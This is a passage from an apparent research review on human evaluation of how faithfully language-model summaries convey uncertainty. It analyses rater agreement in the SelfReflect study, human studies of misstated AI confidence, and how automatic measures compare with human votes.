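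Zhang and colleagues found something similar even after careful screening. The highest agreement between two of their selected workers was a Cohen's kappa of 0.55, while three researchers reached only 0.27 on the same task. Yet the workers' ratings matched expert judgements less well than expected, and Zhang and colleagues concluded that the workers needed more training in correctness.

Some procedures raise alpha without necessarily improving the ratings. In the second round of Fabbri and colleagues' study, experts rechecked scores that differed widely and could see each other's scores. Their alpha rose to 0.71, perhaps partly because they corrected mistakes and partly because they moved towards each other's scores. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) monitored alpha among their crowd raters against a threshold of 0.7. If researchers respond to a low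 alpha by removing raters who disagree with the rest, alpha will rise even when those raters are right.

It is safer to exclude raters for reasons unrelated to how the others voted. Zhang and colleagues raised average alpha from 0.25 to 0.41 just by excluding workers who had failed the attention check.

Showing all the raters the same screen can also bias them in the same direction, and alpha won't reveal it. *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics* (2024) cites a finding that people tend to score a summary lower when they see a reference summary next to it, even a false one.

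Researchers can test whether a rater is self-consistent without using gold items. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) proposes looking for circular choices, in which someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Two of the eight possible patterns for three summaries are circular, so a rater who guesses at random produces one 25% of the time. This test requires giving the same rater all the pairs for a question. Researchers could also show a pair twice with the sides swapped. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022) found in one experiment that it helped to filter out raters who contradicted themselves about which of two systems was better.

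Consistency tests detect guessing, but a rater who always picks the longer summary will usually pass them. Only tasks with a known right answer can expose that habit, and each rater needs to do only a few. If 215 raters each completed three such tasks during the study, the researchers would have 645 answers, enough to estimate accuracy on those tasks to within about three percentage points and to see whether it drops when the better summary is the shorter one.

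## Where raters agreed and where they did not

In the SelfReflect user study, raters nearly always agreed when one of the two summaries they compared was deliberately bad, but much less often when both were reasonable. Kirchhof and colleagues took 200 questions from TriviaQA and drew ten answers to each from Phi-4. Each question had four summaries: a good one and a bad one by Gemini 2.0 Flash, Phi-4's greedy answer, and Phi-4's chain-of-thought summary. Raters saw the question, the ten answers and two of the summaries, and chose the better summary of the answers. Five raters judged each of the six possible pairs, for a total of 6,000 choices.

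### Agreement on each pairing

The study reports agreement between raters as Krippendorff's alpha. If each kind of summary appears equally often in both positions on the screen, two raters pick the same summary with probability of about $(1+\alpha)/2$. The last column uses this conversion.

| Summaries compared | Alpha, with 95% interval | Chance that two raters agree |
|---|---|---|
| Bad and good | 0.988 ± 0.013 | 99% |
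| Bad and greedy | 0.906 ± 0.035 | 95% |
| Bad and chain-of-thought | 0.871 ± 0.048 | 94% |
| Good and chain-of-thought | 0.636 ± 0.064 | 82% |
| Greedy and chain-of-thought | 0.452 ± 0.069 | 73% |
| Good and greedy | 0.441 ± 0.075 | 72% |
| All pairs | 0.723 ± 0.027 | 86% |

An alpha of 0.988 is extremely high. It would result if only three of the 1,000 votes on bad and good summaries each differed from all the other votes on the same summary.

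The overall alpha of 0.723 depends heavily on the mix of pairs, because half of them include a bad summary. Alpha averages 0.92 for those three pairings and 0.51 for the other three, which means two raters agree 96% of the time in the first group and 75% in the second. The 0.51 is more relevant for comparing real ways of stating uncertainty, since nobody would knowingly use a summary with altered facts.

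Alpha also doesn't show which summary the raters preferred, and Kirchhof and colleagues don't report how often raters chose each kind. Raters must have preferred good summaries to bad ones, because the SelfReflect score almost always ranks them that way and matched the raters' majority choices nearly perfectly on those pairs. We don't know whether people preferred greedy answers or chain-of-thought summaries.

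### When both summaries are wrong

Raters agreed slightly less often when they compared a bad summary with one of Phi-4's greedy answers or chain-of-thought summaries than when they compared it with a good summary. Phi-4 wrote these without seeing the ten sampled answers, so some of them may not have matched the samples either.

Kirchhof and colleagues give examples of this from another model, Qwen2.5 72B. All ten of its answers to the A-road question named either the A65 or the A59, but its chain-of-thought summary stated that no single A-road passes through both Preston and Harrogate. For the founding of Valdivia, the summary gave two dates in 1679, a year that appeared in none of the ten answers. A rater choosing between a summary like that and another bad one has little basis for preferring either, so a split vote would not suggest carelessness.

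### When the greedy answer is already a good summary

Raters agreed least when comparing good summaries with greedy answers, and many of those pairs may have been close to ties. In a separate benchmark of 1,000 TriviaQA questions, Phi-4 gave a single answer to 69%. If the 200 questions in the user study were similar, about 138 had only one answer, and the greedy answer was already a good summary.

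The two texts may have been almost identical, because Gemini had to write good summaries in the format and wording of the sampled answers. For example, when Qwen2.5 72B summarised fifty of its own answers about the naval battle of Coronel, it wrote only that the battle took place in the Pacific Ocean. A greedy answer would probably look much the same. The paper mentions no option for rating two summaries as equally good, so raters apparently had to pick one.

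Near-ties can also occur when the sampled answers vary, because the recipe for good summaries allows Gemini to skip any answer that appears only once. For example, seven of Qwen2.5 72B's ten answers to a question about a children's television programme named *The Banana Splits Adventure Hour*, and the other three each named something different. A good summary could leave out those three, and would then match a greedy answer that named the same programme as the seven.

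The 69% figure warrants some caution because the paper gives inconsistent results for Qwen2.5 72B. The share of TriviaQA questions with a single answer is 85% in a table but 50% in an appendix. The 50% matches the model's average over three question sets, so the appendix probably quotes the wrong figure.

Near-ties could account for all of the low agreement. If raters had guessed on the 69% of pairs where the question had a single answer and agreed perfectly on the rest, alpha would have been only 0.31, below the observed 0.441. They must therefore have shared some preference even on the single-answer questions, perhaps for the text with more detail. If they agreed perfectly whenever the answers varied, agreeing on about 60% of the single-answer questions would produce the observed alpha.

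This explanation is an inference from the benchmark run, and the published results don't test it.

### Two patterns of votes with the same alpha

Very different sets of votes on 200 questions can give an alpha of 0.441. Every pair might be equally hard, with each rater having an 83% chance of choosing the more popular summary. Or all raters might agree on 44% of the pairs and guess on the other 56%.

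| | Every pair equally hard | Clear pairs mixed with ties |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with a 5–0 vote | 80 | 95 |
| Questions with a 4–1 vote | 81 | 35 |
| Questions with a 3–2 vote | 39 | 70 |
| Chance that five new raters reach the same majority | 93% | 72% |

The last row matters to anyone who treats the majority vote as the right answer. Five votes are enough to settle most questions under the first pattern, but under the second, the majority on more than half the questions is random, and adding raters wouldn't help.

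Kirchhof and colleagues don't report how many votes were split, but the width of their confidence interval gives a weak clue. If they resampled whole questions, the first pattern would produce an interval of about ±0.066 and the second about ±0.076. The reported interval is ±0.075, which is closer to the second, but they used only 100 bootstrap samples, so the width could be off by about 0.01.

Sorting the pairs by whether the ten displayed answers all agreed would be far more informative. If near-ties explain the low alpha, raters should agree on about 60% of the pairs where the answers were all the same and on nearly all the others. If raters were simply careless, they should agree on about 72% of the pairs in both groups. If they disagreed about how much a missing answer matters, they should agree less often where the answers varied, because the greedy answer leaves one out only in those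 pairs. With roughly 138 questions where the answers were the same and 62 where they varied, the existing votes would be enough to detect a gap as large as the one expected from near-ties.

### Other reasons for low agreement

Low alpha values in other studies have had several causes. In *The Coverage Illusion* (2026), three annotators scored 100 answers from a system that looks up documents before it replies. Alpha was 0.01 for faithfulness to the retrieved documents. The average score was 4.78 out of 5, and the paper attributes the low alpha to how little the scores varied. Annotators can give two equally good answers the same score, so they can agree even when alpha is near zero. If they had to choose between the answers, their votes would split.

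Five people labelled each item in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), and all five agreed on only about a quarter of them. Raters agreed most on two baselines, one of them called "random". The paper concludes that disagreement measures how difficult an item is. The SelfReflect results are consistent with this, since raters agreed most when one summary had altered facts. But careless raters would also do best on the easiest pairs, so the pattern doesn't rule out carelessness.

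Raters can also disagree because they apply different rules. For *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), two authors sorted model replies into three levels of expressed confidence and reached a Cohen's kappa of only 0.498 on their first attempt. They reread their definitions, scored the replies again and agreed on all 359 that both had rated. The replies hadn't changed, so their difficulty can't explain the low initial agreement. One definition put plain statements in the middle level instead of the most confident one, a rule that is easy to overlook. If the SelfReflect raters had different ideas of what makes one summary "best", more precise instructions might have raised their agreement too.

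### The chain-of-thought pairs

Differing priorities may matter more when raters compare greedy answers with chain-of-thought summaries. Two raters agreed on 73% of those pairs, compared with 82% of the pairs that matched good summaries with chain-of-thought summaries. On questions with a single answer, a good summary and a greedy answer are much the same, so raters should agree about equally often in both pairings. The gap of nine percentage points would then come entirely from the 31% of questions where the answers varied, and on those questions it would be about 30 points.

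Such a large gap is plausible because, on those questions, the greedy answer leaves out alternatives, while the chain-of-thought summary may offer the wrong ones. In one example from Kirchhof and colleagues, Qwen2.5 72B was asked what job Edward William McBride did for the king's printer in York. Eight of its ten answers were "printer" and two were "compositor". Its chain-of-thought summary described him as most likely a printer's assistant, but possibly a typesetter or proofreader.

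Careful raters could reasonably choose either the summary or a plain "printer". The summary includes the less common answer, typesetter, as "compositor", but it also adds a proofreader and turns the printer into an assistant. "Printer" alone would match the most common answer but omit the other.

Chain-of-thought summaries also express doubt that the sampled answers don't support. On TriviaQA, Qwen2.5 72B did this on 49% of all questions, or 58% of those where its sampled answers agreed. If Phi-4 behaved similarly, the raters saw many pairs in which one answer was plain and the other included invented alternatives. The published results don't show whether raters penalised the invented doubt, but an analysis of their votes could.

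### What the design leaves out

No pair of summaries in the study listed the same answers with different likelihoods. A rater could have judged most pairs by checking only which names appeared in the ten answers, without noticing whether a summary put the right name first. Even the 99% agreement on bad and good summaries therefore does not show how well people judge likelihoods. Kirchhof and colleagues did make pairs that differed in how they conveyed likelihoods, but used them only to test automatic measures.

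Almost-good summaries were also not among the four types that raters compared. They appeared only among the gold items used to select and check raters, and the paper reports no results for them. Greedy answers are a partial substitute because they usually give one answer too. But an almost-good summary is a shortened version of the good one, so comparing the two isolates the effect of omissions much better.

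The study also lacks a control group that sees the two summaries without the ten answers. TriviaQA consists of quiz questions, so some raters could have rejected bad summaries because they knew the right answer. If people who hadn't seen the sampled answers made nearly the same choices, the high agreement would be poor evidence that the raters had compared the summaries with those answers.

All the answers came from one model and one set of short factual questions, so the results may not apply to longer answers, where raters would have to compare many more claims. The choice of questions also affects how often near-ties occur. Phi-4 gave a single answer on 69% of TriviaQA questions, 36% of Natural Questions and 3% of SimpleQA questions. Natural Questions would probably have been a better choice than TriviaQA, while the answers to SimpleQA questions are often too scattered to summarise. Using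 TriviaQA with a larger model could make near-ties more common, since larger models' answers to its questions tend to vary less.

### Later studies

No replication of the SelfReflect user study seems to have appeared by October 2026, but later studies with human raters address related questions. In *SpanUQ* (2026), for example, five people judged whether 2,000 short pieces of text by Qwen3-14B were true. *SpanUQ* had already estimated the model's uncertainty about each piece by checking whether repeated samples made the same claim. Of the 291 pieces with high estimated uncertainty, 78% were false.

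Among the pieces with low estimated uncertainty, 8.6% were false, because the model had repeated the same wrong claim in every sample. Stating such a claim confidently would be faithful to the samples, so raters judging faithfulness should accept it even though these annotators marked the claim as incorrect. Each annotator had a separate set of 400 pieces, so the study can't show how well people agree with one another.

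*From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) had people compare two texts and rate on a five-point scale which one sounded more certain. They judged the wording without any sampled answers. Studies that compare wording with sampled answers have tended to use software to make the judgement. Eikema and colleagues, for example, used a language model to detect contradictions.

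## What people infer from the wording alone

Most people who use a language model see only one of the answers it could have given. They can't judge from that answer whether its stated uncertainty is faithful, because the same sentence is compatible with many answer distributions. For example, "It was probably Röntgen" reads the same whether the model names Röntgen four times in seven or every time.

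A user can collect more answers by asking again in a new conversation. If the model states an answer without hedging but doesn't give it consistently, a few more attempts will often reveal this. Checking whether "probably" matches how often the model gives that answer would take many more.

Researchers can still measure how confident the wording makes people in an answer. To assess faithfulness, they can compare that confidence with the model's own. To assess calibration, they can compare it with how often the answers are correct, as most studies do.

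### Confidence in ordinary explanations

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues asked 301 people to estimate the probability that a model's answer was correct. The participants, native English speakers in the United States recruited through Prolific, each judged answers to 40 questions. They saw the question and the model's explanation of its answer, but not its numerical confidence. In the first experiment, 122 people read ordinary explanations. The other 179 read explanations with altered wording and length.

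Steyvers and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM2 each answer 350 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection of exam-style questions on many subjects, and had GPT-4o mini answer 336 questions from TriviaQA. For the multiple-choice questions, they measured the model's confidence as the probability it gave to the letter of its answer. At temperature 1, a model that replies with a single letter picks each letter about as often as its probability implies, so this measure is close to the answer's share of the answer distribution. For the trivia questions, they asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability of "true", which doesn't measure how often the model would repeat the answer.

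They compared both the model's confidence and people's estimates with correctness. Their first measure, expected calibration error, sorts $N$ estimates into bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$ and averages the gap between the mean confidence in each bin and the share of correct answers:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,|\mathrm{conf}(B_m) - \mathrm{acc}(B_m)|$$

The second measure, called discrimination, is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. The last column of the table includes only the responses from the second experiment whose wording matched the model's confidence.

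| Measure and model | Model's own confidence | People, ordinary explanations | People, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, GPT-3.5 | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
| Calibration error, PaLM2 | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| Calibration error, GPT-4o mini | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |
| Discrimination, GPT-3.5 | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| Discrimination, PaLM2 | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| Discrimination, GPT-4o mini | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

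People given ordinary explanations were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, while the models' own confidence was a much better guide. The explanations evidently left out information that the models had. On the multiple-choice questions, people mostly erred by being too confident.

Some of that overconfidence may come from how the researchers chose the questions. They balanced the sets across levels of model confidence, which made the questions harder than usual. GPT-4o mini got 85% of a larger sample of 5,000 trivia questions right, but only 63% of the 336 in the study. A participant who correctly expected 85% from such a model would have been 22 points too high. The choice of questions can't be the whole explanation, because PaLM2 was about as accurate on the chosen questions (50%) as on the full set (51%), yet people's calibration error was largest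 for it.

The study comes close to testing faithfulness, but it doesn't report the gap between a person's estimate and the model's confidence on the same question. A low calibration error doesn't show that this gap is small. Someone who ignored the explanations and answered 55% every time would have had almost no calibration error on the GPT-3.5 questions, because the model got 55% of them right. Steyvers and colleagues have published their data, so other researchers could calculate the gap for the multiple-choice questions. It would still be imperfect evidence of faithfulness, because participants estimated how likely an answer was to be correct, not how often the model would give it.

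Participants' own knowledge probably had little influence on the multiple-choice results. When they chose an answer themselves, they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right on 33% of the questions and the model was right on 39%. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were no better at estimating the model's accuracy. Hard questions are therefore useful for studying wording, because people have little other information to base their judgments on.

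### The effect of longer explanations

In the second experiment, each explanation opened with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure", "I am sure" or a close variant. Explanations were long, short, or only the opening phrase and the answer. The median length was 64 to 115 words for the long explanations and 24 to 34 for the short ones, depending on the model, and 9 for those with only the phrase and the answer.

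For all three models, people were more confident in answers that were hedged less. They were also more confident when explanations were longer, even though longer explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their score for telling them apart was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only a hedge, and the statistical analysis favoured no difference.

The length effect also matters for faithfulness, because longer texts made people more confident even when the question, answer and level of hedging were the same. The wording therefore can't have matched the model's confidence equally well at every length. But longer explanations also contain more reasons, and the experiment can't separate the effect of the reasons from that of the extra words.

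Readers also differed from one another. Steyvers and colleagues averaged each person's estimates for each of the nine versions and correlated these averages between pairs of people. The mean correlation was about 0.55 in both multiple-choice experiments and 0.34 for trivia. Some of the disagreement is noise, because each average covered only four or five questions. The rest is consistent with the differences in how people read single probability words.

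Prompting a model to sound unsure can also change its answer. GPT-3.5 had chosen option A for a physics question, but one of its low-confidence explanations cast doubt on A and then gave D as the correct answer. A participant who was asked whether "the answer" was correct couldn't be sure whether that meant A or D. Researchers should check that the rewording hasn't changed the answer.

### Wording that follows the model's confidence

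The improvement in the table's last column is simulated. Participants saw low, medium and high confidence wording regardless of how confident the model was, and the researchers later kept only the responses where the wording happened to match the model's confidence. For GPT-3.5, they matched "not sure" to model confidence up to 0.65, "somewhat sure" to between 0.65 and 0.75, and "sure" to anything higher.

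The researchers chose these cut-offs because they gave the best results on the same data, which makes the improvement look larger than it would with cut-offs fixed in advance. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, calibration error was 0.203 and discrimination was 0.649, so a little over half of the improvement remains on both measures. The results also don't show what would happen if the wording always matched the model's confidence, because people might then learn to take the hedges more seriously. Another experiment with 81 people, in which the models rewrote their ordinary explanations to sound more or less sure, produced similar gains.

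With matched wording, people's estimates for GPT-4o mini had a lower calibration error than the model's own confidence. The model was somewhat underconfident on these questions. People's better calibration is a good result if the standard is accuracy, but it means their estimates can't simply have reproduced the model's confidence. In a study of faithfulness, that difference would be an error.

Better estimates also didn't help people answer more accurately. In the multiple-choice experiments, matched wording helped people recognise which answers were doubtful, but people didn't know enough to correct them.

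All three models date from 2024 or earlier, so the sizes of these gaps describe older models, but misstated confidence persists. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), models gave their confidence in each of four options, only one of which could be right, so the confidences should have added up to 100%. When the answer was presented as the model's own, the average total was between about 198% and 315%, depending on how the researchers measured confidence. When it was presented as the user's, the average total was between 135% and 243%.

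Recent experiments have compared people's judgments with whether the AI's answer was correct. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people's average confidence in the model's responses stayed between 3.44 and 3.62 on a five-point scale in all four conditions, which presented uncertainty information at different levels of detail. People were more confident when the model was right, so they had some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) likewise asked participants whether they thought the AI's answer was correct. Neither comparison shows whether people had an accurate idea of what the model would answer if asked again.

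### Whether people notice misstated confidence

Most people don't notice a moderate bias in stated confidence when they get no feedback. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024), 126 people identified the city in photographs with help from a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time. Its stated confidence averaged 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. After ten photographs, only 11 of the 42 people with the overconfident AI recognised its overconfidence, and 12 of the 42 with the underconfident AI recognised its underconfidence. Choosing at random among the three possible descriptions would have given about 14 correct answers in each group.

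The bias affected their decisions on the next 30 photographs. After seeing the AI's advice, people's accuracy rose by 11.9 points with the well-calibrated AI, 7.2 points with the overconfident one and 6.5 points with the underconfident one. They accepted more wrong advice from the overconfident AI and rejected more correct advice from the underconfident one.

In a second experiment, another 126 people got feedback after each of the first ten photographs and saw the overall accuracy at the end. The researchers also told them at the start whether their AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. This time, 31 of 42 recognised the overconfident AI and 32 of 42 the underconfident one, so about a quarter of each group gave the wrong description despite having been told the answer. Because they had been told, the result doesn't show that ten rounds of feedback are enough for people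 to recognise a miscalibrated AI.

Ten answers were too few to settle the matter anyway. An AI that was correctly 80% confident would get seven or fewer out of ten right about 32% of the time. Even someone who keeps count would need more than 100 answers to have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point bias with at most a 5% risk of a false alarm.

Knowing about the bias didn't help people use the AI much better. With the overconfident AI, they accepted wrong advice less often but rejected correct advice more often, and their accuracy improved by 8.0 points, not significantly more than before. They also trusted its predictions less, although its accuracy hadn't changed.

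People respond much faster to larger errors. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, used a betting game with 60 invented questions that nobody could look up. For each question, participants saw a simulated AI's answer and percentage confidence, bet up to ten cents on whether the answer was right, and learned the result immediately. After the first ten questions, some groups saw a run of wrong answers given with 70% to 100% confidence.

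| Confidently wrong answers | Average bet, up to question 40 | Average bet, after question 40 | Correct judgements, up to question 40 | Correct judgements, after question 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6 cents | 6.8 cents | 92% | 92% |
| 1 | 6.2 cents | 6.4 cents | 87% | 88% |
| 3 | 5.9 cents | 5.9 cents | 84% | 82% |
| 5 | 5.4 cents | 5.3 cents | 86% | 90% |
| 7 | 5.5 cents | 5.5 cents | 80% | 86% |
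| 9 | 5.6 cents | 5.8 cents | 72% | 84% |

The figures up to question 40 start after the run of wrong answers. One wrong answer didn't lower bets by a statistically significant amount, but three did. After nine, people's judgements recovered considerably, but their bets stayed about a cent below those of the group that saw none. Correct answers given with low confidence also lowered bets, but by less. When only the maths or only the trivia questions were affected, people bet less on both kinds.

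The answers that Dhuliawala and colleagues call calibrated weren't calibrated in the usual sense, because the AI was right 70% of the time on these but its confidence averaged only 57%. Its answers were always right when its confidence was above 55% and always wrong when it was below 45%. Someone using the best possible rule would judge about 91% of the answers correctly, and the group without misleading answers did roughly that well. With immediate feedback, people can evidently learn how a system's confidence relates to its accuracy, even if they can't take the numbers literally.

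In real use, people rarely get feedback this quickly. Feedback on correctness also can't teach them about faithfulness. If a model named Becquerel every time and said it was certain, its statement would be faithful, but a participant in the betting game would lose money and learn to distrust it. Researchers could adapt the game by having participants bet on whether the model will give the same answer again, then showing them one more sampled answer.

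### What people make of several answers

Seeing more answers lets people consider how consistent a model is, but they tend to treat consistency as evidence of truth. In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust*, Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) showed each of 19 people at a university three displays of GPT-4's answers to one question: a single answer, ten answers, and ten answers with similarities highlighted. Participants rated their workload, their trust in the system and how human it seemed. The display had no significant overall effect on any of these ratings, though a study this small could easily miss one.

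In interviews, participants drew different conclusions from how much the model's answers varied, so their reactions might cancel out in an average. Several took agreement among the answers as a sign of reliability, and one said that if the main answer never changed, "I wouldn't even check Google." When the answers disagreed, another concluded that the model had no idea what it was talking about, but a third thought the variety made it seem knowledgeable.

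On one of the questions, a logic puzzle, relying on agreement would lead people to the wrong answer. In the display without highlighting, eight of the ten answers began by naming Keira, though some of them later contradicted themselves. The other two named Clarissa, the correct answer. A summary faithful to the ten answers should put Keira first, even though someone looking for the truth should reject her. Swoopes and colleagues displayed a sample of the answer distribution but asked about trust, so their ratings don't show whether people understood how often the model would give each answer.

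Larger studies also find that inconsistency makes people more wary. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), participants relied less on a model's responses when they were inconsistent. They agreed with the inconsistent model's answers 62% of the time, or 57% if they had first watched a video presenting language models as machines. The study measured how much participants relied on the model but not how they estimated its answer distribution.

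*One vs. Many* (Lee, Son and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people extract accurate information from several AI-written passages, some of them wrong. It found that inconsistency between passages made the AI seem less capable but improved comprehension, most clearly when people read two passages. However, two answers are far too few to judge whether an AI's stated uncertainty matches its answer distribution.

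## Testing automatic measures against the ratings

Human ratings are too slow and expensive to repeat for every new model, so researchers also want automatic measures. Kirchhof and colleagues developed one, the SelfReflect score, and used their raters' votes to compare it with an LLM judge and several other measures.

### How the SelfReflect score works

The score turns the formal standard of faithfulness into a fill-in-the-blank test. If a summary captures everything in the sampled answers, it should be just as useful as they are for guessing a word missing from the model's next answer. The calculation needs a second language model, the predictor, and has five steps:

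1. The model under test gives a fresh answer at temperature 1, and software hides one word of it.
2. The predictor reads the question, the summary and the rest of the fresh answer, and gives a probability for every word that could fill the gap.
3. The predictor does the same again with 50 sampled answers in place of the summary.
4. Software flattens both sets of probabilities and takes half the sum of the absolute differences between them.
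5. Software repeats this for each word of 50 fresh answers, skipping common words such as "the", and averages the results over 1,000 questions.

The distance in step 4 is the one from the estimation format, applied to words instead of whole answers.

One example from Kirchhof and colleagues hides the surname in "The first Australian Prime Minister Edmund _ was elected in 1901." Before flattening, the predictor gives Barton 70%, Deakin 28% and Fisher 1% when given the summary, and 78%, 18% and 1% when given the sampled answers. The differences are 8, 10 and 0 points, and half their sum is 9 points, or 0.09.

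The predictor tends to put nearly all the probability on one word, so flattening gives more weight to synonyms and other less likely words. If the three surnames were the only options, flattening would change their probabilities from 78%, 18% and 1% to about 46%, 34% and 19%. The distance would shrink from 0.09 to about 0.02.

The full calculation takes 67 minutes on eight Nvidia A100 chips. A smaller version with 500 questions, ten sampled answers and ten fresh ones takes nine minutes, and Kirchhof and colleagues consider it good enough for use during development. With only one sampled answer and one fresh one, the test no longer works, because the greedy answer then scores better than a summary of several sampled answers.

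Kirchhof and colleagues prove that a summary meets the formal standard exactly when the two predictions match for every hidden word. The score still needs testing, because the proof is about true probabilities and the score uses the predictor's estimates of them. The proof also assumes that the summary was written from the sampled answers, which isn't the case for greedy answers or chain-of-thought summaries.

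### The Nobel scores

For the Nobel example, Kirchhof and colleagues simplified the calculation by using the same seven answers as both the sampled and the fresh answers. Scores are in thousandths, and lower is better.

| Summary | Score | Where the predictions differed most |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed summary | 78 | The Zeeman effect, plus some noise, mostly on names |
| Names summary | 84 | Details of the laureates' work |
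| Flipped summary | 92 | The same details, plus Röntgen and Becquerel |
| Greedy answer | 102 | The missing names and all the details |

The detailed summary scores 78 even though it leaves out only the Zeeman effect, so the scores can't be read as percentages. Kirchhof and colleagues acknowledge that the scores are hard to interpret without a baseline.

The score ranks the flipped summary above the greedy answer, but the invented readers in the estimation example did slightly worse with the flipped summary. Their estimates were only an illustration, so they don't show that the score is wrong.

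The fill-in task may cause the score to penalize wrong likelihoods too little. It hides one word at a time, so the predictor sees "Wilhelm Conrad _" and can supply "Röntgen" whether the summary ranks him first or last. A summary's likelihoods should matter more when the answer is a single word, such as "A65", because the rest of the sentence doesn't reveal it. Kirchhof and colleagues don't report results by answer length, so this remains a guess.

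The predictor's general knowledge could cause a similar problem. Kirchhof and colleagues reasonably argue that it affects both predictions equally and should cancel out. But words the predictor gets right from general knowledge alone can't show any difference between two summaries.

### Agreement with the majority of raters

In the user study, Kirchhof and colleagues compared the summary each measure favored in every pair with the majority vote of the five raters. The LLM judge scored each summary from 0 to 10. The embedding measure converted each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then calculated how close the summary was to each sampled answer. The table shows Krippendorff's alpha between each measure and the majority vote.

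| Summaries compared | SelfReflect | LLM judge | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad and good | 0.990 | 0.940 | 0.750 |
| Bad and greedy | 0.850 | 0.920 | 0.799 |
| Bad and chain-of-thought | 0.850 | 0.930 | 0.477 |
| Good and chain-of-thought | 0.599 | −0.015 | 0.331 |
| Greedy and chain-of-thought | 0.329 | 0.267 | 0.490 |
| Good and greedy | 0.489 | −0.063 | −0.363 |
| All pairs | 0.690 | 0.517 | 0.435 |

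The LLM judge was very good at spotting bad summaries. On two of the three pairings that include one, it did slightly better than SelfReflect, though the confidence intervals overlap. On the pairings without a bad summary, it did little better than chance. A measure that always rejected the bad summary and otherwise chose at random would get an alpha of about 0.5 across all pairs, close to the judge's 0.517.

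When good summaries were compared with greedy answers, SelfReflect matched the majority about 74% of the time, the LLM judge 47% and embeddings 32%. These percentages are converted from alpha in the same way as those for pairs of raters. Embeddings probably did so badly because a text that names several answers isn't very close to any single one of them.

In comparisons between greedy answers and chain-of-thought summaries, embeddings had the highest alpha, at 0.490 compared with 0.329 for SelfReflect. The intervals overlap here too, so the lead could be due to chance. A greedy answer looks like the sampled answers, so embeddings should usually score it higher than a summary. Their agreement with the majority of raters suggests that most raters also preferred greedy answers. SelfReflect doesn't score either type higher overall, since Phi-4's greedy answers and chain-of-thought summaries both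 averaged 89 on TriviaQA.

The LLM judge in this comparison was Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, a small model from 2024 that SelfReflect also used as its predictor. A current frontier model might do much better with the same prompt, so the result isn't a good reason to dismiss LLM judges in general.

### Comparing the score with a single rater

Kirchhof and colleagues describe SelfReflect's 0.690 as close to the 0.723 between human raters. But 0.690 measures the score's agreement with the majority of five people, while 0.723 measures agreement between individual raters. A majority is usually easier to agree with than one person because it is more reliable.

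If every rater agrees with the consensus equally often and every pair is equally hard, an alpha of 0.723 between raters means that each one agrees with the consensus 92.5% of the time. A sixth rater would then match the majority of the other five 92% of the time, for an alpha of about 0.84. SelfReflect matched the majority about 84.5% of the time, so it would be clearly worse than a sixth rater.

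The 0.84 is an illustration, and the highest value possible under this reasoning. If the votes were a mix of pairs on which everyone agrees and pairs on which everyone guesses, the majority would be no easier to agree with than a single rater. The sixth rater's alpha would then be 0.723, and Kirchhof and colleagues' comparison would be fair. The table gives the range between these two extremes for each pairing.

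| Summaries compared | One person against the majority (estimated) | SelfReflect against the majority |
|---|---|---|
| Bad and good | 0.99 | 0.990 |
| Bad and greedy | 0.91 to 0.95 | 0.850 |
| Bad and chain-of-thought | 0.87 to 0.93 | 0.850 |
| Good and chain-of-thought | 0.64 to 0.78 | 0.599 |
| Greedy and chain-of-thought | 0.45 to 0.63 | 0.329 |
| Good and greedy | 0.44 to 0.62 | 0.489 |

SelfReflect falls below the range on four of the six pairings, although its 95% interval reaches the bottom of the range in all four. It is probably somewhat worse than an additional rater, but it may be just as good at comparing good summaries with greedy answers, where near-ties are most likely.

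A proper test would compare both the measure and a person against the same votes. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) sets aside one rater at a time and checks whether that rater or the LLM judge agrees better with the remaining raters. According to *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), this procedure requires the same people to rate every item. That was not the case in the user study, so the procedure can't be applied to SelfReflect with those ratings.

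Omar and colleagues therefore propose a version that works without records of who cast which vote. It draws items at random from the data, takes three human votes on each and calculates alpha. It then replaces one vote per item with the automatic measure's output and calculates alpha again. Disagreement is 1 minus alpha, and by default the measure passes if the swap raises disagreement by less than 10% in at least 95% of repetitions.

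SelfReflect's published figures aren't enough to determine whether it would pass, because the result depends on how the raters' votes were spread across pairs. By a rough calculation, if every pair were equally hard, replacing one of three raters with SelfReflect would raise disagreement by about a third, far over the limit. If raters were unanimous on some pairs and purely guessing on the rest, disagreement would rise by about 8%, just under the limit. Researchers could run the test if they had the individual votes.

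Omar and colleagues tested 18 language models on 20 datasets. The models passed in 71 of 201 combinations, and in 95 when each combination used its best prompt.

### Pairs with a known right answer

Kirchhof and colleagues also tested the measures on pairs of summaries constructed so that one was better. The table shows how often each measure gave the better summary a better score. Most of these comparisons isolate a fault that the user study did not.

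| Better summary | Worse summary | SelfReflect | LLM judge | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Bad | 98.8% | 98.3% | 96.5% |
| Good | Almost good | 93.2% | 47.3% | 65.5% |
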